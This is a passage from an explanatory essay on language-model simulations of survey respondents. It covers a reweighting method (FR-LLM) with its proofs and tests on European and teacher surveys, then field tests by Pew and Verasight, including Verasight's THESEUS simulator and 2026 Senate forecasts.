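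For two items, the procedure can match the target totals only if some table with those totals uses only combinations of answers present among the candidates at the start (Kojadinovic and Martini, 2023, *Copula-like inference for discrete bivariate distributions with rectangular supports*). For example, if no candidate supported only the library, every library supporter would also support the tram, so no weights could produce 70% support for the library and 60% for the tram.

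Huang and colleagues generate 16 candidates for each simulated person, pool them within each group and fit the weights. When a target can't be reached, they move it to the nearest percentage the candidates allow. They then draw complete questionnaires in proportion to the weights.

If the pool is small, a simulation may contain many copies of the same records. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) warns that reweighting a fixed sample can cause this repetition and can't create new combinations. The problem was minor in FR-LLM's test on European values. The weighted pool was as informative as an equally weighted pool 58% as large, and the largest miss on any target was 0.13 percentage points. With only one candidate per person, the largest miss was 19.5 points.

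### Splitting the remaining error

Let T be the real joint distribution, Qₐ the result of reweighting to the estimated percentages and Qₜ the result of reweighting to the true ones. Huang and colleagues prove that

KL(T‖Qₐ) = KL(T‖Qₜ) + KL(Qₜ‖Qₐ).

The term KL(T‖Qₜ) is the dependence error, which would remain even if every percentage were right. The other term is the marginal error, caused by wrong target percentages.

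Suppose that in the real town 48% of people support both projects, 12% only the tram, 22% only the library and 18% neither. In total, 60% support the tram and 70% the library. The true odds ratio is 3.3, which is lower than the candidates' odds ratio, so the candidates exaggerate the link between the two answers. Their KL divergence from the real town is 0.0384. Reweighting them to match the true percentages removes 0.0297 of this and leaves a dependence error of 0.0087, which no choice of weights for single answers could remove.

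The theorem requires the respondent model to give nonzero probability to every combination of answers found among real people. It also requires the true and estimated percentages to lie strictly inside the range that reweighting can reach. Even when both conditions hold, reweighting makes the joint distribution less accurate if the marginal model's percentages are worse than the candidates' own, in the sense that KL(Qₜ‖Qₐ) exceeds KL(Qₜ‖P).

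A real pool of candidates does not meet the condition on combinations. Twelve items with six options each allow about 2.2 billion combinations, while the test on European values averaged about 3,100 candidates per group. The KL divergence is infinite if any person's combination is missing from the pool. The researchers therefore prove a weaker result for finite pools, an upper bound on the total variation distance that grows with the share of people whose combinations are missing.

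### Tests on values and teachers

One test used the 21-item Human Values Scale from round 11 of the European Social Survey (ESS). Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to be humble and modest, and say how much each person is like them. The answers measure ten values, including tradition, security and hedonism. The ESS has used a new 20-item version since round 12, according to *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025), so simulations of current rounds would have to use new wordings.

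The other test used 12 items from the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) that ask teachers how well they can manage a classroom, teach, and engage students. The OECD's *TALIS 2018 Technical Report* (2020) documents the survey.

Huang and colleagues call each value or teaching skill a construct. For the ESS they trained on nine items covering four values, using 28,268 respondents, and kept back twelve items covering the other six. For TALIS they trained on eight items from 12,000 teachers and kept back the four on student engagement. Each survey then provided three tests: unseen constructs in familiar countries, familiar constructs in unseen countries, and both at once. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B and compared FR-LLM with three alternatives:

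- the untrained model;
- single-question training, which draws each answer independently;
- sequential training, which shows the model earlier answers but always in the same order, and updates it after each item instead of each questionnaire.

Here are Qwen's errors on the ESS in unseen countries. An error of 0 is a perfect match. The alpha error is the average difference between human and simulated values of Cronbach's alpha. The item error is the Jensen-Shannon divergence for single items, and the combination error is the same measure for the full set of answers to one construct.

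| | Alpha error | Item error | Combination error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.625 | 0.084 | 0.175 |
| Single-question training | 0.493 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Sequential training | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| FR-LLM | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

Single-question training gets the percentages right but makes the scales look far less reliable than they are. Sequential training corrects most of the reliability error but triples the error in the percentages. Its item error was the larger of the two in 11 of the 12 combinations of survey, test and model. FR-LLM avoids this trade-off and had the lowest alpha and combination errors in all 12.

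The size of the advantage varied. The next table gives the results for Qwen in all six tests.

| | Alpha error: sequential | Alpha error: FR-LLM | Combination error: single-question | Combination error: sequential | Combination error: FR-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS, unseen constructs | 0.084 | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| ESS, unseen countries | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
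| ESS, both | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| TALIS, unseen constructs | 0.094 | 0.008 | 0.144 | 0.058 | 0.043 |
| TALIS, unseen countries | 0.076 | 0.003 | 0.150 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| TALIS, both | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.040 | 0.029 |

New questions were harder for the model than new countries, as Cao and colleagues had found for single-question training. The unseen constructs came from the same scales as the training items, with the same answer options and a similar style of wording, so the tests don't establish that the model could link answers in a different questionnaire.

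### Which part does the work

FR-LLM differs from sequential training in its random order, its loss for whole questionnaires and its reweighting, so the tables above can't attribute the improvement to any one of them. A breakdown of the ESS test on unseen constructs with Qwen is more informative. (These figures come from a re-evaluation and can differ slightly from those above.)

| | Alpha error | Item error | Combinations within a construct | Combinations across two constructs |
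|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-question training | 0.363 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.099 |
| Sequential training | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| FR-LLM's candidates, not reweighted | 0.076 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.071 |
| FR-LLM | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.059 |
| Candidates reweighted to human percentages | | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

Training on linked answers accounted for almost all of the improvement in alpha, and reweighting made alpha slightly worse. Even before reweighting, the candidates' percentages were much better than those from sequential training, so the random order or the loss for whole questionnaires probably matters more than the projection.

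The last row uses human answers that a real user wouldn't have. It suggests that most of the remaining error in combinations comes from wrong percentages. A research team with reliable crosstabs for its new questions, but no linked answers to them, might therefore get much better results by using those crosstabs as targets.

The background descriptions contributed less than the linked answers. When the researchers removed all background details from the prompts, the alpha error rose only from 0.078 to 0.102, while the item error rose from 0.024 to 0.042. The respondent model evidently reproduces most of the correlation within a scale by using the person's other answers, which is desirable if people of similar background hold different values.

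The simulated questionnaires were also useful for predicting real people's answers. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each answer from a person's other answers and background, then tested it on real respondents. Its average loss was 1.421 when trained on FR-LLM's questionnaires and 1.411 when trained on human ones. Assigning equal probability to six options would give 1.79. In the Lithuanian audit, regressions trained on untuned models' answers predicted worse on average than using the mean for everyone.

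### A thousand questionnaires

Few surveys have 28,000 respondents, so Huang and colleagues repeated the ESS test on unseen constructs with 1,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing.

| | Alpha error | Item error | Combination error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.494 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Single-question training | 0.406 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| FR-LLM | 0.066 | 0.054 | 0.022 |

The errors in alpha and combinations were close to those of the full run, so a modest number of linked questionnaires may be enough to learn how answers within a scale are related. The item error more than doubled, from 0.024 to 0.054. Some of that increase is probably noise, because spreading 1,000 test respondents over as many as 144 groups leaves few people in each. The researchers did not repeat sequential training on the small sample.

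### Setting a price

The pricing exercise used a survey about small treats, with 294 people for training, 97 for development and 97 for testing. The researchers estimated demand at any price by adding up the monthly purchases of everyone whose last purchase was in a high enough price range. They used each method's simulated customers to choose a price and the number of units to stock, then calculated the profit if the 97 real customers behaved as their answers implied.

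The untrained model chose a price of 300 yuan (about $43) and predicted 1,197 purchases a month per 1,000 customers, but the real answers implied 317. If each unit costs 150 yuan and the shop buys enough to meet the predicted demand, it would spend about 180,000 yuan on stock and take in about 95,000.

FR-LLM produced the highest profit at both unit costs, 50 and 150 yuan. Its lead over sequential training was small, and the 95% intervals for the difference included zero at both costs, so the exercise doesn't show that FR-LLM leads to better pricing decisions than sequential training. The researchers also chose these two costs after the original run, which had used a cost of 8 yuan. In addition, the price of someone's last purchase is a poor measure of the most they would pay.

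### Short scales and missing comparisons

Most of the evidence on joint structure concerns very few items at a time. Each of the six unseen ESS constructs has two items. For two items with equal variance and correlation r, alpha is 2r / (1 + r), so it adds no information to that correlation. The TALIS constructs have four items each. By comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko's coverage gap uses 100 answers per person.

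The comparisons across two constructs cover more items at a time, four or five in the ESS and eight in TALIS. FR-LLM had the lowest error in all eight comparisons, but its errors were much larger than within single constructs. With Qwen in unseen ESS countries, the error was 0.081 across two constructs and 0.009 within one. Sequential training had far better alphas than single-question training but did worse in all six ESS comparisons across two constructs, because its good links within each scale did not make up for its wrong percentages.

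The combination error also seems to pool people from all backgrounds, while the item error compares people within groups. FR-LLM's combination error is often below its item error, which couldn't happen if both were measured on the same population, because two distributions of answer combinations are at least as far apart as the distributions of the single answers they contain. A low combination error therefore doesn't guarantee realistic combinations among, say, young women in one country.

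Even on short scales, FR-LLM matches human data less closely than a second human sample does. Two random samples of real respondents differed by 0.007 in alpha on the ESS test with unseen constructs, about a tenth of FR-LLM's error. Huang and colleagues calculate that their method closes 86% of the gap between the untrained model and human resampling; by the same calculation, sequential training closes 85%. The results come from two fairly small models, each fine-tuned with a single random seed.

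The method's main practical drawback is that its training data must record several answers from each person, which published toplines and crosstabs don't. Bang and colleagues' personas don't need such data.

A researcher who does have linked answers could also use them without a language model, for example to fit the kind of Gaussian copula that beat every language model in Kumagae and Kaneko's comparison. The study doesn't include such a baseline. For familiar questions in unseen countries, an even simpler alternative is to reweight the real questionnaires from the training countries to match the marginal model's percentages for the new country. Every combination of answers in that simulated population would come from a real person. The respondent model is harder to replace when the questions are new, but that is also where its advantage over sequential training on the ESS was smallest for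 Qwen.

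## Field tests by polling organisations

Most of the experiments described so far scored simulations against academic surveys such as the ANES. The Pew Research Center and the commercial firm Verasight have tried simulated respondents on the questions pollsters routinely ask, including questions about recent events. Both organisations depend on interviewing people, and Verasight sells such surveys, so both have a stake in the results. But Verasight published the prompt, question wordings and errors for its most ambitious simulation of national opinion, so outsiders can check part of its reasoning.

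*AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's website, describes two cases in which simulated answers reached the public as polls. Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the answers came from language models run by the company Aaru. The Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people. Counting all 487 as respondents would shrink the usual margin of error from 5.1 to 4.4 percentage points, even though no more people had been interviewed.

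### Pew's digital twins

In September 2026, Chapekis and colleagues at Pew tested whether AI-generated data could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. They used digital twins, simulated respondents that answered from profile information. The study covered standard opinion questions, topical questions, factual knowledge and how certain the twins sounded. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, and their errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults.

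The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. Exaggerated group differences strengthen correlations between answers, as in the two-party example, while near-unanimity limits them, as the Fréchet bounds imply. A simulated survey could therefore have a realistic average correlation even though some of its correlations are far too strong and others far too weak.

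Pew's results also changed with the AI model. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, likewise found that three leading models answering questions from ten US and Canadian surveys sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They also rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

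Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than the survey's average answer would have been if used for every group. That baseline contains no group differences, but it uses the actual human average, which the models had to estimate. A model that reproduced the group differences perfectly could still be less accurate than this baseline if its estimates were ten points too high for every group.

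### Verasight's attempt to build the best simulator

Verasight's first test, in 2025, gave GPT-4o-mini the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents and asked it to predict their answers to three questions. Its estimate of President Trump's approval rating was off by only about four points, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). But the model predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of him, and errors for small subgroups reached 30 points. On a new question about housing rules, it put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

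Richer profiles and newer models didn't solve the problem. The second test added voting records, an opinion on tariffs, step-by-step reasoning and GPT-5. These changes improved the estimate of voting intentions for Congress but worsened the estimate of Trump's approval. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* records an error of 11.3 points on immigration. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff (2026) extended a third test to non-political subjects. The average error across its 52 questions was 14.5 points per answer option.

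For the fourth test, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulator they could, which they named THESEUS. It works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens, with their demographic traits and location, from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.
2. Use about 15,000 earlier Verasight respondents to fit statistical models that predict party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits from demographics and location. Give each simulated person a value for each trait.
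3. Have GPT-5.4 reason through each profile and state a probability for every option of 16 questions.
4. In one variant, shift these probabilities halfway towards the model's direct estimate of national opinion.
5. Weight the simulated people to match Census figures and the political attitudes of Verasight's respondents, then average their probabilities.

The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied greatly between questions.

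| Question | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, Democrat or Republican | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 |
| Whether military operations in Iran are a good use of money | 4.6 |
| Tariffs | 5.3 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
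| Willingness to vote for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Federal budget choices | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two results are close to what another human poll would achieve. With 1,000 random respondents, chance alone moves a share near 50% by about 1.3 points on average. But these results depend a good deal on human data. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in answers to these two questions, according to Morris and colleagues. The weighting step makes those traits match Verasight's own respondents, whose answers also supplied the percentages treated as the truth.

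Morris and colleagues conclude that THESEUS works where political identity largely determines the answer and fails on questions about recent events, institutions and trade-offs. The Venezuela result, the largest error, fits this conclusion well, since GPT-5.4's training data ended before the strike. The next four largest errors may have another cause, because they were all on topics named in the prompt. The prompt stated that many Americans have never considered DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform or deportation policy, and that "don't know" should often be the most likely answer for people who pay little attention. Either this instruction produced too many "don't knows", or the researchers singled out topics that were already difficult. Running the same questions without the instruction would show which explanation is right.

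Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as expected if the error comes from bias and not sampling noise. Combining GPT with Claude also left the average error essentially unchanged. Morris and colleagues infer that different model families share the same biases, but an unchanged average doesn't establish this, because two models can have equally large errors on different questions and groups, which is closer to what Ratto found. Having the model reason through the profile lowered the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompts made the results worse on most questions because the simulated people all moved towards the opinion the news summary suggested.

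The errors were much larger within parties than in the national figures: 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. THESEUS made Democrats too conservative and Republicans too liberal, and these errors partly cancelled out when the parties were combined.

### Why THESEUS flattened the parties

Pew's twins exaggerated group differences, as did the simulated partisans in Bang and colleagues' controlled tests, but THESEUS pulled each party towards an even split. One possible reason for the difference is the topic, because Ratto found that the same models compress group differences on some subjects and exaggerate them on others. However, Verasight's own first test also exaggerated at least one group's views, with GPT-4o-mini overstating Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points, according to Futurism. The design of THESEUS probably matters too.

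The second step is the most likely cause. Pew's twins and the personas in Verasight's first test started from profiles of people, in which party, ideology and past vote are correlated. THESEUS predicted each of these traits with a separate model. If it also drew them independently, many simulated Democrats would have voted for Trump.

Suppose half the people in a demographic group are Democrats who voted for Kamala Harris and half are Republicans who voted for Donald Trump. Drawing party and vote separately produces four equally common types of people, two of which don't exist in the real group. Suppose also that the language model gives Harris-voting Democrats a 5% chance of approving of Trump, Trump-voting Republicans a 95% chance, and the two mixed types a 50% chance.

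| | Approval with real profiles | Approval with traits drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5% | 27.5% |
| Republicans | 95% | 72.5% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

The topline is exactly right and both parties have moved towards the middle, even though the language model made no mistake. Morris and colleagues checked the predicted traits by comparing their national percentages with real ones, which can't detect broken links between traits. They found it paradoxical that THESEUS moved the parties towards the middle but did not understate how uniform Black voters, young people and graduates are. Broken links would explain this too. Race, age and education came from real Census records, and the statistical models used such traits to predict political attitudes, so their links to those attitudes survived.

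The output format could add to the flattening. In Verasight's earlier tests, the model gave one answer per person, which turns a 70% chance of support into certain support. THESEUS averaged the model's stated probabilities, so any caution in them carries over to the party figures. Extra "don't knows" also shrink the gap between parties. If 85% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats support a policy, moving a quarter of all answers to "don't know" reduces the gap from 70 points to about 53.

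The optional shift towards national opinion is a less plausible explanation. It changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so lowering two groups from 90% and 10% support to about 85% and 6% narrows the gap between them by only two points.

A direct test would run one model twice on the same real respondents, first with their actual political traits and then with separately predicted ones. If the parties flattened only in the second run, the problem would be how Verasight assembled the profiles, and a better method of drawing traits jointly could fix it.

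### The 2026 midterms

Elections allow a stricter test because a model can't have had access to results that don't exist yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races, fixed five weeks before the vote. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a population table calibrated to the 2024 election results and to Pew's figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The table compares the predicted margins with preliminary returns from 5 November.

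| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in favour of Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error that remains after removing this average | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, since the squared total error is the squared average error plus the variance around it. It shows that the synthetic forecasts ranked the races almost as well as the polls did, and that about two thirds of their extra squared error came from a larger lean towards Republicans. With only 14 races, the difference is suggestive at best. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that human polls, too, generally understated the Democrats' advantage, although they got the direction of the election right.

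Verasight also compared the synthetic voters with subgroup estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. The synthetic voters mostly reproduced the direction of demographic differences (a correlation of 0.79) but understated their size. Errors were largest among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Past behaviour is the weakest guide to these groups, so tying the personas to the 2024 results may have made the forecasts respond too slowly to a swing.

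In *Polling Without People*, a group of political scientists (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) obtained the opposite lean, towards the Democrats. They gave synthetic voters biographies and memories of important events, and gave some of them recent news as well. The voters then answered questions by going through the stages that survey researchers have identified in people. In a single week's simulation of the House elections, the Democrats led by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Polls generally understated the Democrats, so the simulation may have been less than ten points from the result, but it still favoured them far too much if the polls were even roughly correct.

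Jonaitis and colleagues see progress because their additions moved the estimate in the right direction compared with voters described only by demographics. They acknowledge that a leftward bias persists and that they can't separate the effects of all the additions. Together, the two experiments suggest that a synthetic poll's partisan lean depends heavily on its designers' choices.

### The case for synthetic polls

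Vendors can reply that outsiders built the simulators used in these tests. YouGov (2026), a polling company that offers digital twins, argues that performance depends on the quality of the underlying data, and that its twins draw on continuously updated information about real people. Such updates would address one failure in Verasight's tests, where the model had no information about a recent event. They would not by themselves stop a model from overstating what party or education implies about someone, so YouGov's twins need the same kind of test, with their answers fixed before the human survey begins.

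Stronger favourable evidence comes from predicting experiments. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and cites new work by the economist Eva Vivalt, in which the models forecast the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. But a trial's result is usually an average difference between two groups, so a simulator can predict it well and still give individual simulated people the wrong combinations of answers. Bang and colleagues' simulated publics responded to news texts in roughly the right pattern but several times too strongly.

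Campaign consultants may need only a prediction. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Greenwood (2026) grants that synthetic respondents may be useful for some predictions but insists that they are fundamentally different from people.

### Measurement or forecast?

Under Recht's distinction between measuring and forecasting, a synthetic election poll is legitimate as a forecast. Economic growth, incumbency and presidential approval also predict results quite well, and any such forecast can eventually be checked against the vote count.

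The percentage of the public that favours single-payer health care is harder to determine, because nobody will ever count it. Morris and colleagues conclude that synthetic samples are predictions of public opinion, not measurements, even when they are accurate. Human polls contain new information from the people they describe, although they also rely on models. Few people respond, so pollsters weight the answers they get, and as Recht points out, some adjust election polls using the same kinds of predictors as forecasters. If opinion shifts unexpectedly, respondents' answers can still reveal it, while a language model's answers will change only if someone gives it evidence of the shift.

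Recht also asks, about Pew's study, why we should trust the humans on an online panel if synthetic and human samples disagree. The answer depends partly on how the pollster recruits them. According to Pew Research Center, someone with five AI-run accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at a dollar a survey, could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. On Pew's own panel, where each person has one account and receives fewer than two surveys a month, the same person would earn about $22. A simulator calibrated to an open survey could therefore be fitted partly to answers from other language models.

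The long dispute over the unstable survey answers Converse found shows that even a perfect human panel would not settle what an opinion is. A simulator's developers can avoid that dispute by claiming only to forecast what a specified human survey would find, which anyone can check by running the survey. They can do the same for the joint distribution by forecasting the correlations or combinations of answers in that survey's data.

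Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion, and that its published results come only from what real people report. Pew accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but it regards asking real people as a core principle of polling, so better accuracy would not answer its objection.

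### Checking answers nobody has collected

A practical objection to simulators is that researchers can check them only against human data, and a researcher who has that data doesn't need the simulator. In Verasight's results, THESEUS did best on Trump's approval and the vote for Congress, which pollsters already measure constantly. A researcher could not have predicted from its small errors there that it would be off by 12.8 points on Venezuela.

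Researchers can test how well a method transfers to new questions by withholding some human answers, as Suh and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did. Verasight has prepared another test by simulating answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before its results are published.

Tests on hidden questions justify trust only in answers to similar questions. Half of THESEUS's 16 errors were above six points and half below, so the average of 6.6 is a poor guide to the error on a new question unless the researcher knows which kind of question it is. A vendor could help by sorting the hidden questions into types before the test, for example by how strongly party predicts the answers and how recent the subject is, and publishing the errors for each type.

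Testing how answers to different questions are related also requires several answers from each person that are hidden from the model. Verasight scored THESEUS only on toplines and crosstabs, so its figures can't show whether a simulated person who supports DC statehood holds the other opinions that real supporters hold.
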